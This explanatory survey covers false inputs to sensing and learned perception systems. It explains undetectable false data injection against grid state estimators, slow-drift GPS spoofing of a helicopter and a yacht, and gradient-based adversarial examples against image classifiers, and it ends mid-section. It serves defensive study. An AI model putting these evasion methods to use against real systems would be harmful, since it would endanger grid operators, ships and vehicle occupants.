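# Plausible false inputs to learned perception systems, and whether anti-jamming defences stop them

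## How a plausible false input differs from jamming

A learned perception system is a trained model that turns sensor data into information about the world, such as object classes, positions or depths. For example, the camera software that shows the current speed limit on a car's dashboard takes in an array of pixel values and outputs "speed limit 50". Such a model is usually in the middle of a longer chain. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) describes the chain in a self-driving car as camera, pre-processing, model and brakes, so a wrong class from the model leads to a wrong movement of the car.

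An attacker can interfere with this chain in several ways. Jamming drowns out or blocks the true signal, so information is lost. A pneumatic drill does this to a telephone call, and the listener knows immediately that she cannot hear. Spoofing sends a sensor or receiver a counterfeit signal, either instead of the true one or alongside it, as when a caller imitates a relative's voice. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained model gets it wrong, though a person would still judge it correctly. If a spammer pads an advertisement with harmless words and the filter lets it through, the padded email is an adversarial example, because a reader still sees an advertisement. The padding is the perturbation, the change whose size or power one can measure. Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker places chosen examples in the training data so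 that the trained model makes errors later. The spammer could do this by opening a few hundred email accounts and marking his own advertisements "not spam" until the filter learns to pass them.

Definitions of jamming and spoofing vary. In *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020) classify attacks by effect, calling those that hide an object jamming and those that add one spoofing. Classifying attacks by method is more useful when discussing defences, because a filter acts on the signal regardless of the attacker's goal. Sending forged pulses to make a pedestrian vanish from a distance sensor's data is then spoofing, even though it hides an object.

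Counterfeit signals, adversarial examples and poisoned data all look legitimate, whereas jamming usually does not. The term "plausible false input" covers all three. A defence designed for noise or interference carries over if it also works against these inputs.

### A formal statement

Let f be the trained model and C a plausibility check, meaning any test that accepts or rejects an input by whether it looks legitimate. An input x' is a plausible false input if

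C(x') = accept, and f(x') is false of the world.

An ordinary photograph that the model happens to misinterpret also meets both conditions. Such errors occur at random and usually benefit no one, whereas an attacker searches for an x' that produces the error he wants.

Modas and colleagues give a narrower definition, for adversarial perturbations. They start from a genuine signal x, apply a perturbation v to it and write the result as g(x). The perturbation is adversarial if

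f(g(x)) ≠ f(x), with D(g(x), x) < ε and g(x) ∈ Φ,

where D measures the distortion, ε limits it and Φ is the set of legitimate signals. This fits an altered photograph well. It fits a signal forged from scratch badly, since there may be no genuine x from which to measure the distance. The limit on distortion is also a peculiar sort of check, because no defender can run it: the defender holds only the altered input and has no clean copy for comparison. In effect it stands in for a person who would look at the picture and find nothing odd.

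### Knowledge, effort, notice and response

A jammer can often work with very little knowledge of the target. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) classifies attacks on control systems by what the attacker knows about the system beforehand, which data the attacker can read while it runs, and what the attacker can disrupt. Denial of service, which includes jamming, can require no prior knowledge of the system. At the other extreme, a covert attack requires complete models of the plant, the controller and the anomaly detector. But some false inputs also require no model of the system. In a replay attack, the attacker records genuine readings and plays them back later, which requires only the ability to read and overwrite the system's data.

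There are also exceptions on the other side, where jamming requires detailed knowledge. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of physical attacks on sensors, classifies sound attacks on motion sensors as requiring such knowledge whether the aim is to drown out the reading or to forge it, because the attacker has to know the sensor's resonant frequency. The contrast in knowledge is therefore a tendency, though a deceiver always needs to know enough to pass the particular check in the way.

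Jamming and false inputs also differ in the power they need. A jammer has to overwhelm the true signal at the receiver, which takes more power as distance increases. A false input depends more on its form than on its power, and a perturbation of an image can be too small for a person to see. Deception is still not always cheap. In the ratings of Xiao and colleagues, blinding an optical sensor with a laser can be done from more than ten metres away with hand-held equipment that costs less than $100, though holding the beam on a distant target often requires a fixed stand. Injecting false voice commands into a microphone by ultrasound is mostly cheap too. Radiated electromagnetic interference, which can either drown or forge a reading, generally requires bulky and expensive equipment at very short range. The preparation an attack needs is a better guide to its difficulty than the price of its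 hardware.

The victim of jamming usually notices a white camera frame, a lost signal or a jump in the noise level. Spoofing produces what Xiao and colleagues call "seemingly legitimate but erroneous measurements", and only the value on the display changes. But jamming can go unnoticed when a system treats missing data as a sign of safety. Modas and colleagues review experiments in which continuous ultrasound drowned out the echoes returning to ultrasonic parking sensors. The sensors then failed to detect a parked vehicle, which led to collisions during parking. A sensor of this type reports an obstacle when an echo comes back, so a missing echo is interpreted as a clear road. Whether jamming raises an alarm therefore depends on whether the system is designed to distinguish "nothing there" from "no data".

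If the system does detect the loss, it can sound an alarm, switch to another sensor, hand control to a driver or stop. A false input that passes the checks triggers none of these responses, and the system acts on it as it would on a true one. In a control loop the consequences can be worse than a single wrong step, because the loop keeps correcting a deviation that does not exist. Xiao and colleagues mention camera stabilisers that shook the camera in response to false motion readings. They also report that flight controllers tolerate most of the rapid oscillations that sound induces in a gyroscope, so ordinary resistance to disturbance does help in that case. But a gyroscope measures the rate of turn, so even a small constant error in its readings adds up to an ever larger error in heading.

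Attackers can also combine the two methods, for instance by jamming a satellite receiver until it loses the true signal and then sending it a forged one.

### Five kinds of plausibility check

Suppose a car's perception system reports a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. The designer can use five kinds of check to test the data behind that report.

Range and format checks are the simplest. They test whether the sensor could deliver such a value, such as a distance within its reach, and whether the data have the right structure, such as a message with all its fields. Random corruption often fails these checks, but an attacker adds them to the constraints that the false input must satisfy. Goodfellow and colleagues give the example of malware, which must still be a valid executable and do its damage after the attacker alters it.

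Statistical checks compare properties of the input, such as its noise level or the spread of its values, with those of the inputs the system normally receives. Heavy jamming changes these properties a lot, but slightly altering a genuine input may change them only a little.

Physical and temporal checks rely on the world moving in regular ways. A pedestrian at 20 metres cannot be at 5 metres a tenth of a second later. Teixeira and colleagues describe a common form of the test from control engineering: a filter predicts the next reading from a model of the process and the commands already given, and an alarm goes off if the actual reading differs from the prediction by more than a threshold. The engineer sets the threshold by the rate of false alarms that the plant can tolerate, so an attacker can falsify readings without setting off the alarm if the differences stay below it. The bias injection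 attack in the same paper can push a process into an unsafe state even if the attacker has limited knowledge of the model and doesn't know the current state, though a detector may catch it if the bias does not meet certain conditions. A falsified reading can also hide a physical change. In one attack that the paper cites, the attackers pumped water out of an irrigation system while corrupting the water level measurements.

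Agreement checks compare data from different sources. For example, when a pedestrian appears in the camera data, the system looks for a matching object in the data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Sensor fusion, which combines several sensors into one estimate, often includes such a comparison. Sources other than sensors can also be used. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest a map of known stop signs as a failsafe for a car whose camera model misreads one. According to Xiao and colleagues, papers on sensor attacks commonly recommend cross-checking as a countermeasure, but it assumes that some of the sensors are out of the attacker's reach.

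The fifth kind is human inspection, by a driver, a control-room operator or someone who looks through training images. An adversarial example passes it almost by definition, because the person still sees the altered stop sign as a stop sign. To catch the error, the person would have to compare the picture with the model's answer, and there is seldom time for that in a moving car.

### The blind direction of an agreement check

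Of the five, agreement looks the most demanding, because the attacker has to satisfy several sources at once. It also has a gap that one can write down exactly. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, described it for power grids, in an extended version of a paper from 2009. A control centre infers the state of a grid, chiefly the voltage angles at its nodes, from meter readings. In the linear approximation that engineers often use,

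y = Hx + e.

Here x holds the n unknown state variables, y the m readings and e the measurement errors. The m × n matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state. There are normally more readings than unknowns, which makes it possible to check the readings for errors. The control centre uses least squares to find the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. It then computes the residual y − Hx̂, the part of the readings that the estimate does not explain. If the length of the residual exceeds a threshold, the centre concludes that at least one reading is bad.

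The smallest useful example has three equally accurate sensors measuring the same quantity. There is one unknown, H is a column of three ones, and x̂ is the average of the readings. With readings of 10.1, 9.9 and 10.0, the estimate is 10.0 and the residual is (0.1, −0.1, 0), which has length √0.02, or about 0.14. If each sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the operator accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is about 0.24, so the readings pass. An attacker could then add 5 to one, two or all three readings.

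| Sensors altered | Readings | Estimate | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.14 |
| one | 15.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 11.7 | 4.2 |
| two | 15.1, 14.9, 10.0 | 13.3 | 4.1 |
| three | 15.1, 14.9, 15.0 | 15.0 | 0.14 |

One false sensor sets off the alarm by a wide margin. Three false sensors leave the residual exactly where it was and move the estimate to 15. The algebra is short. Suppose the attacker adds an error a = Hc to the readings, for any c. The best-fitting estimate then becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

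(y + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = y − Hx̂.

The c cancels, however large it is, because Hc is exactly the change the readings would have shown if the state of the world had really moved by c. A test of whether the readings fit together therefore cannot distinguish these false readings from true readings of a different state. Lowering its threshold would only produce more false alarms.

The same test works well against noise. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 in three sensors typically shift the average by about 0.06, because part of the error lies along the blind direction, but the rest appears in the residual. Noise could move all three sensors by 5 together only if each erred by fifty standard deviations in the same direction.

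In the row with two altered sensors, the alarm goes off. The standard next step for grid operators has long been to discard the reading with the largest residual, after allowing for each meter's accuracy, and run the test again. Here that reading comes from the unaltered sensor, which reads 10.0 against an estimate of 13.3. Once it is removed, the remaining readings of 15.1 and 14.9 agree, the residual falls back to 0.14 and the estimate becomes 15. Power engineers already knew this effect from faults that happen to be correlated. *Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2014) uses it as a method of attack, in which the bad-data detector itself removes readings that nobody has touched.

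In the three-sensor example, an attacker must control all three sensors to deceive the system perfectly. In a grid, the attacker needs a much smaller share of the meters, because each state variable affects only a few of them and so most entries of H are zero. Liu and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find an undetectable error, and their simulations show that far fewer can be enough. On a test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, 10 compromised meters were enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen variable. They also show that an attacker can exploit the tolerance that the threshold leaves for ordinary noise. This gains little in the three-sensor example, where an attacker who controls only the third sensor could add about 0.24 to its reading and shift the estimate by 0.08 before triggering the alarm.

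Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is hard to carry out. The attacker must know H, which changes with every maintenance job and outage and which normally only the control centre has. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. The linear model is less accurate on large grids, and an experienced operator may notice that the resulting picture looks odd. Kim and colleagues reduce how much the attacker must know about H, and test their method on grids with 14 and 118 nodes. Apart from noise, all genuine readings are combinations of the columns of H, so an attacker who collects enough readings can estimate the space those columns span without a plan of the grid.

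Cameras and LiDAR do not obey a linear equation, but the argument does not really depend on one. Any check that tests only whether sources agree will accept readings that some possible scene would have produced. A source that the attacker cannot alter helps, because it forces one entry of a to zero and leaves fewer errors of the form Hc for the attacker to choose from. Adding more sensors of the same kind may not help. Xiao and colleagues note that redundant sensors do not protect against interference that travels along power or signal cables, since it can reach all of them.

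### What the attacker knows

Whether an attacker knows H is one instance of the distinction between white-box and black-box attacks, which runs through the whole literature. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can build a copy of the system to test inputs on. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge and has to rely on the system's outputs or guess. The reference for these terms is the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The OECD's entry on *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) still listed the March 2025 edition in May 2026.

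Vassilev and colleagues count the training data as part of white-box knowledge. Between white-box and black-box attackers they place a range of grey-box attackers, who may know the architecture but not the parameters. They concede that the white-box assumption is very strong. It is used mainly to test a system against the worst case. It also covers adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence they must get past. A defence tested only against attackers who don't know about it has not been tested much.

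Attackers often don't need to know a model's internals. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker who can submit inputs and read the answers can often find an adversarial example with fewer than a thousand queries. Attacks computed on a substitute model also frequently work on the real one. Outside the laboratory, attackers use much cruder methods. The identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain, and found that 100 were adversarial. The people behind those pages had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

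Labels such as "black-box" need some care when one compares sources. Xiao and colleagues call an attack "black-box" if it requires no details of the particular sensor, regardless of what it requires about the model behind the sensor. Such an attack can still require close knowledge of the model to make the forged reading produce a chosen false conclusion.

NIST's taxonomy also sorts attacks by stage, by what the attacker can control and by goal. For models that classify or predict, it distinguishes three goals: availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. Jamming corresponds roughly to availability breakdown. Plausible false inputs are integrity violations, in which the system produces outputs that serve the attacker's objective. Evasion, NIST's term for altering the inputs to a trained model, is one such violation. Poisoning falls under both integrity and availability,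 because training data chosen by an attacker can make a model err on a few selected inputs or degrade it for all users.

The fit is incomplete, because NIST defines the field by attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. This excludes a counterfeit satellite signal that misleads an ordinary receiver. Conversely, Xiao and colleagues leave physical adversarial examples, such as altered road signs, out of their survey because, they argue, these exploit no weakness of the sensor.

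## Counterfeit satellite navigation signals

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position with fixed formulas and is not trained on data, so it is not a learned perception system. Counterfeit satellite signals are still the best case to start with, because engineers have spent decades developing defences against both jamming and spoofing. Both sets of defences are now mature, and researchers have tested many of them on real signals.

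### Why suppressing noise does not suppress a counterfeit

Each Global Positioning System (GPS) satellite broadcasts its orbit and the time of transmission. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies this by the speed of light to get a distance. Four such distances are enough to calculate the receiver's three coordinates and the error of its clock. The signals travel more than 20,000 kilometres and arrive about fifty to a hundred times weaker than the noise in the receiver.

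The receiver can find them because it knows what to look for. Each satellite multiplies its signal by its own code, a fixed sequence of +1s and −1s called chips. The civil code runs at 1.023 million chips per second and the data beneath it at 50 bits per second, so each bit spans N = 20,460 chips. The receiver multiplies the incoming signal by its own copy of the code and adds up the result over one bit. Suppose the signal has amplitude A and the noise in each chip is an independent random value with standard deviation σ. If the copy lines up with the signal, the signal adds up to NA. The noise values partly cancel and add up to only about √N σ. The ratio of signal power to noise power therefore rises from A²/σ² to

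(NA)² / (√N σ)² = N · A²/σ².

Engineers call this factor of 20,460 the despreading gain. It is about 43 decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten.

Correlation makes noise jamming difficult. If a noise jammer reaches the receiver with 1,000 times the power of the true signal, correlation reduces the jamming to about a twentieth of that signal's power. A counterfeit that carries the right code gets the same 43 dB gain as the true signal, so if it arrives twice as strong, it stays twice as strong. The code is public, and Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues note in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) that civil GPS signals typically carry no encryption or authentication.

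Radar repeaters exploit the same fact. A radar that sends a long coded pulse compares the returning signal with a copy of that pulse, which makes a true echo stand out from the noise. A repeater on an aircraft records the pulse and sends it back after a short delay. The repeated pulse gets the same gain as an echo, so the radar shows a target behind the aircraft, 150 metres further away for each microsecond of delay. If the repeated pulse starts on top of the true echo and gradually falls behind, the radar's tracker may follow it and lose the aircraft. Radar designers counter this by changing the code from pulse to pulse. The repeater can then no longer send a pulse early to make a false target appear closer to the radar than the aircraft, but it can still copy each pulse on arrival and create false targets further away.

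### Jumps and slow drifts

A counterfeit signal with a perfect code can still produce an implausible position. Something like this happened off Long Beach, California, late on 29 January 2026. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, reconstruct the event from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), over which ships broadcast their GPS positions to avoid collisions. One container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots, although container ships are typically designed for 19 to 25, and a tanker's exceeded 30.

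It is uncertain whether this was spoofing. Haley and Goward call the container ship's track consistent with "GPS spoofing or other GNSS disruption" (GNSS is the general term for satellite navigation systems). The Los Angeles/Long Beach Harbor Safety Committee's *Minutes of the Two Hundred-Sixth Meeting of the LA/LB Harbor Safety Committee* (2026) give a GPS testing event as the likely cause and mention only outages. Seven ships reported outages, which lasted from minutes to almost an hour. Some ships lost only one of their two GPS units, and the ships at anchor noticed nothing. A receiver about to lose a jammed signal can also produce wildly wrong positions, so jamming alone might explain the jumps.

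A simple physical check catches a container ship reported at 100 knots, whatever the cause. Raymaker and colleagues searched AIS data for spoofing with a set of such checks, which flag a ship if it appears on land, exceeds 60 knots, or turns up more than 5 kilometres from the position a filter predicted using its previous course and speed. They chose 5 kilometres because harmless errors can reach hundreds of metres. They also require at least 70% of the points in a 30-minute window to look wrong. The worst jumps off Long Beach lasted only a few minutes, so this rule would probably have missed them.

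Such checks do not detect a slow drift. AIS reports from a moving ship come at most about three minutes apart. In that time, a false drift of one knot shifts the reported position by 93 metres, far less than 5 kilometres. The filter then uses the reported position in its next prediction, so the discrepancy does not build up.

In June 2012, at White Sands in New Mexico, a University of Texas group used a drift of this kind against a small unmanned helicopter, sending it counterfeit signals from more than half a kilometre away. The signals made the hovering helicopter appear to climb, so its autopilot descended, and a safety pilot had to take over to prevent a crash (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014, *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing*).

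A year later the group took its equipment aboard a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's consent. The counterfeit signals began in line with the true ones, grew stronger until the yacht's receivers followed them, and then gradually moved away. No alarm sounded, but the display showed the yacht drifting off its track. Each time the crew corrected, the yacht moved further off course while the display showed it returning. In *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* (2017), Bhatti and Humphreys explain that this is hard to notice at sea because an attacker can make the deviation look like the effect of a slowly changing ocean current, which bridge officers expect and routinely correct for.

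Even crude false positions can do harm if nobody has installed a check to catch them. *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* (Kassas) reports that ships in the Persian Gulf have given positions on land without triggering any alarm. Other false tracks are less crude, looking smooth for each ship but odd when the whole fleet is viewed together. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) describes ships off the United Arab Emirates that appeared to sail towards the Strait of Hormuz in long straight lines in March 2026.

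### Interference in 2026

Many counts combine jamming and spoofing, and observers can disagree about which occurred even in a single case. The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 and stayed there for more than five weeks. Kassas attributes the grounding to jamming, but Raymaker and colleagues attribute it to spoofing. They have a false track to compare with the true one, and they found the same pattern at the same place in data from January 2025.

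Few sources give figures for spoofing alone. AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks* quotes the International Air Transport Association's report for 2025, in which reported jamming is up 67% from 2023 and reported spoofing is up 193%. These growth rates do not show which is more common. In Aviation Week's *Spoofing*, a manager at the avionics maker Honeywell cites 6,000 spoofing events that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reported for 2024, a quarter of them during approach. At sea, Raymaker and colleagues examined more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025 and found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 with strong evidence of spoofing. Their method looks for large jumps that affect many ships at once, so the total would not include slow drifts aimed at a single ship.

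The official counts for 2026 mostly combine jamming and spoofing. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, received 940 reports of GPS interference from aviation in the first four months of 2026, against 1,704 in all of 2025, and 119 vessels experienced interference in Finnish waters over the same four months (*Satellite navigation service interferences in Finland*, 2024, updated May 2026). Traficom's *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* (2026) reports that its monitoring also detected spoofing that spring, but gives no separate count. It attributes the interference to jamming that Russia uses to protect its own critical assets. Around the Strait of Hormuz, the Joint Maritime Information Center counted more than 600 disruptions in 24 hours in early March (JMIC, 2026). A researcher who runs a tracking service estimates that around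 900 flights a day are affected worldwide (Hunt, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, 2026).

Pilot reports greatly understate the amount of interference. Workshop slides from ICAO (2026), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, put the ratio of pilot reports to detected events between 2.6% and 8.1% from December 2025 to May 2026. A rise in reports can therefore mean that there is more interference or that pilots are reporting more of it.

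### Anti-jamming defences against a spoofer

Power monitoring can detect both jammers and strong counterfeits. A receiver constantly adjusts its amplification to the incoming power, so having to turn it down unusually far is a sign of either one. Humphreys, Bhatti and colleagues (2012) recorded a set of attacks for testing defences, *The Texas Spoofing Test Battery*. In some of the recordings the counterfeit is about ten times as strong as the true signal, but in others the two are almost equal, and power monitoring alone gives little sign of the attack.

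If the attacker keeps the power low, however, the true signal is still present, and where the two signals overlap they distort the peak that the receiver gets when it correlates them with the code. Wesson, Gross and colleagues (2018), in *GNSS Signal Authentication via Power and Distortion Monitoring*, combined measurements of power and distortion. On more than 25 recordings, their detector raised an alarm in every jamming and spoofing attack, with false alarms on a single channel in under 0.6% of tests. Power monitoring therefore works partly against counterfeit signals too, and measuring distortion covers much of what it misses. The detector has to measure the distortion while the signals still overlap, because a counterfeit that has moved well away from the true signal no longer distorts the peak.

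Filtering works against a jammer that transmits on a narrow band or in short bursts, because most of the signal is untouched and a filter can cut out the affected frequencies or moments. It does not stop a good counterfeit, which has the same spectrum as the true signal and is present at the same times. A filter that removed the counterfeit would remove the true signal too.

An antenna array can combine the outputs of its elements so that signals from one direction cancel out. This looks like the anti-jamming defence most likely to work against spoofing too, because a spoofer often sends all its counterfeit signals from one antenna, while the real signals come from satellites spread across the sky.

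The usual method of steering an antenna array's null does not block counterfeit signals about as strong as the true ones. It minimises the array's total output power, on the assumption that anything above the noise must be interference. This works against jammers because the true signals lie below the noise. But such counterfeits also lie below the noise, so the array has no excess power to cancel and places no null.

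The direction becomes visible once the receiver has correlated with the codes. Take two antennas separated by a vector b. For a signal arriving from the direction of the unit vector uᵢ, the difference in phase between the antennas, in cycles, is

Δφᵢ = (b · uᵢ) / λ,

where λ is the wavelength, about 19 centimetres for the civil GPS signal. Satellites in different parts of the sky give different values. Counterfeits from a single antenna all give the same value, apart from whole cycles, whichever satellite they imitate. Psiaki, O'Hanlon and colleagues (2014) tested this on a yacht under live spoofing, in *GNSS Spoofing Detection Using Two-Antenna Differential Carrier Phase*, and detected attacks within a fraction of a second. Detection was harder at the start of an attack, when the true and false signals were similar in strength and interfered with each other.

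An array can also remove counterfeit signals. Daneshmand, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues (2012), in *A Low-Complexity GPS Anti-Spoofing Method Using a Multi-Antenna Array*, locate the spoofer by the combined power of its many codes arriving from one direction, and place a null there. An anti-jamming antenna can therefore be reused against spoofing if the designer replaces the rule that steers it. It is still vulnerable to a spoofer with several transmitters in different places, because an array of M elements can null at most M − 1 directions, and each null also blocks any satellite in that part of the sky.

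Using several ordinary receivers is a cheaper way to apply the same idea. Traficom recommends placing them on different parts of a ship to protect against interference. If a single transmitter deceives all of them, they compute the same position even though they are many metres apart. Tippenhauer, Pöpper and colleagues (2011), in *On the Requirements for Successful GPS Spoofing Attacks*, show that an attacker can deceive a group of receivers with known spacing from very few places. The ship's software must compare the positions to detect spoofing. A second receiver that is used only when the first one fails adds no protection against it.

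**Inertial fallback.** An inertial navigation system calculates position by adding up measured accelerations and rotations, and needs no radio signal. Its errors grow with time, so aircraft use satellite positions to correct it. Jamming stops these corrections and leaves the system to work alone for a while, whereas spoofing supplies false corrections that can corrupt the inertial position too. EASA lists deviations in combined inertial and satellite positions among the common symptoms of spoofing. Hunt reports that false signals also reach aircraft clocks, weather radar and the ground proximity warning. Pilots sometimes switch off terrain warnings because so many are false, Hunt adds, which removes a safety system without any jamming.

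The inertial system can also check satellite positions and reject those that disagree with its own prediction. In *An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position*, Tanil, Khanafseh and colleagues (2018) simulated this check for an aircraft on approach. When a gust moves the aircraft, the inertial sensors measure the movement, and the monitor detects a spoofer whose signals do not reproduce it. The monitor failed only against a spoofer that could track the aircraft with unrealistic accuracy and no delay.

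Results on cars are less encouraging. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, studied a positioning system for self-driving cars that combines satellite, inertial and LiDAR data. The system resists spoofing most of the time, but it relies heavily on the satellite position when its other sources are uncertain. Their attack waits for such a moment, then rapidly increases the false offset. In simulations on six recorded drives, it pushed the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the wrong lane in at least 91%. Whether inertial backup protects a given system therefore depends on how much weight the system gives it when it is most vulnerable, and an adaptive attacker can time the attack for that moment.

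**Integrity checks.** Aircraft receivers test whether their measurements fit together, a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Engineers designed it mainly for a satellite with a faulty clock. The distance that the receiver measures to satellite i is

ρᵢ = |sᵢ − p| + cb + eᵢ,

where sᵢ is the satellite's position, p the receiver's position, c the speed of light, b the clock error and eᵢ a small measurement error. With four unknowns, a fifth satellite gives the receiver something to check, and a sixth normally allows it to identify and discard one bad measurement. This is the residual test from the power grid again, with the same blind direction. A spoofer who forges every signal can pick any false position p′ and clock error b′ and send signals that produce the distances |sᵢ − p′| + cb′.

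RAIM does help if the spoofer forges only some of the signals, for example those from GPS but not those from Europe's Galileo satellites. Even then, as with the three sensors, the receiver may discard the true signals as faulty if the counterfeits outnumber them.

### Signal authentication and replay

Unlike all these defences, cryptography directly addresses the underlying weakness, that anyone can produce a valid signal. Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication has authenticated its navigation message for all users since July 2025. The satellite sends its data with a short tag computed from the data and a secret key, then publishes the key about half a minute later. The receiver recomputes the tag and checks that the key belongs to a chain whose starting point carries Galileo's digital signature. A forger can read the key once it is public, but by then receivers no longer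 accept tags made with it. To reject late tags, the receiver needs an independent clock accurate to within tens of seconds.

The authentication tag protects the message's contents but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to compute its distances from the satellites. An attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with data, tags and keys intact. In the simplest replay, all the signals arrive late by the same amount. The receiver treats this common delay as an error in its own clock and computes the position of the antenna that made the recording. To choose the false position, an attacker has to delay each satellite's signal by a different amount.

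A good clock limits how late a replayed signal can arrive without being detected. If a receiver loses the true signals for a minute, perhaps because of jamming, and its quartz clock is uncertain by one part per million, the clock may be wrong by 60 microseconds, in which light travels 18 kilometres. A replay delayed by less than that looks like ordinary clock error. A receiver that has tracked the true signals without a break has much less uncertainty in its clock, so it can detect a far smaller jump in signal timing.

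Encrypting the spreading code, as military systems do and as Galileo plans to do for a further service, makes counterfeiting considerably harder. An attacker without the code gets no despreading gain and so has to pick individual chips out of noise many times stronger than they are, though a large dish antenna helps. Even without the code, an attacker can replay the whole band, noise included.

### Learned spoofing detectors

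Since 2024 researchers have published many detectors that learn to recognise spoofing from examples. In *Detecting GNSS Spoofing Using Deep Learning*, Borhani-Darian, Li and colleagues (2024) give a neural network the correlation between the incoming signal and the code over a range of delays and frequencies. A true signal produces one peak in this correlation, and a counterfeit adds another. They report better results than existing methods, especially when the signal is strong relative to the noise. *GPS-IDS* (Abrar, Islam and colleagues, 2024) instead compares a car's movements with a physical model of how the car should respond to its controls, and a trained model classifies the differences.

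Deliberate attempts to evade such detectors are much rarer than new detectors. *Unveiling the Stealthy Threat* (Dasgupta, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) comes close to such an attempt. Its attacker follows a car, imitates the same set of satellites the car can receive, and changes the forged satellite distances gradually, particularly during turns. The forged distances correlate with the genuine ones with an R² between 0.99 and 1. A detector trained on normal distances would therefore have little basis for flagging them, though this similarity is weaker evidence than measuring how often a trained detector misses the attack.

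Small perturbations can fool neural classifiers of radio signals, so a neural spoofing detector presumably has the same weakness. If the detector examines the signal after correlation, however, the despreading gain reduces any perturbation that does not match the code, along with the noise. The attacker then has to build the perturbation from further copies of the code, with chosen delays and strengths, while keeping the receiver tracking the main counterfeit. This gives the attacker less freedom than changing the pixels of an image would, but it does not guarantee that the attack will fail. Researchers often test learned detectors on the Texas recordings, most of which date from 2012 and contain attacks that were not designed to evade such detectors.

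## Image classifiers under random noise and under chosen perturbations

Most research on adversarial examples has used image classifiers, which assign each picture to a class such as "stop sign". Image classifiers also suit a comparison with jamming because noise is easy to define for them. Researchers add an independent random value to every pixel, much as a camera sensor does in poor light. They can then measure how far a defence against random changes also protects against changes chosen by an attacker.

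Most of the experiments use three public collections of labelled pictures. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or n = 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and classifiers usually receive its photographs at 224 × 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. Each number runs from 0 to 1, and an ordinary image file stores it in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004.

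Two common measures of a perturbation δ are its maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, and its Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single number. The Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it grows with both the number of pixels altered and the size of each change.

### Computing an adversarial example

Training uses a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when a model with parameters θ gives a low probability to the correct class y of picture x. The training software computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the picture x. This gradient has one entry for each number in the picture, and the sign of the entry shows whether raising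 or lowering that number increases the loss.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The attack raises or lowers each pixel value by exactly ε. In one demonstration, an ε of 0.007 changed the predicted class of an ImageNet photograph. A test on MNIST used a much larger ε of 0.25, but people can still read the altered digits easily because the originals are almost pure black and white. One type of neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

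Their explanation starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the image by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose all n weights have the same size m and each number changes by ε. If the signs of the changes are random, their effects mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about εm√n. If each sign matches the sign of its weight, the score changes by εmn. The matched perturbation therefore changes the score √n times as much, or about 55 times on CIFAR-10 and almost 390 times on ImageNet, even though each number still changes by only ε.

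The same effect gives a satellite receiver its despreading gain, with the code in place of the weights.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the linear explanation to hold, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. Many networks are linear in pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, with more changes of piece in the direction of the attack than in random directions. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation. However, counting the pieces does not show how much the slope differs between them, and the one-step attack works well in practice.

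A stronger attack takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard test:

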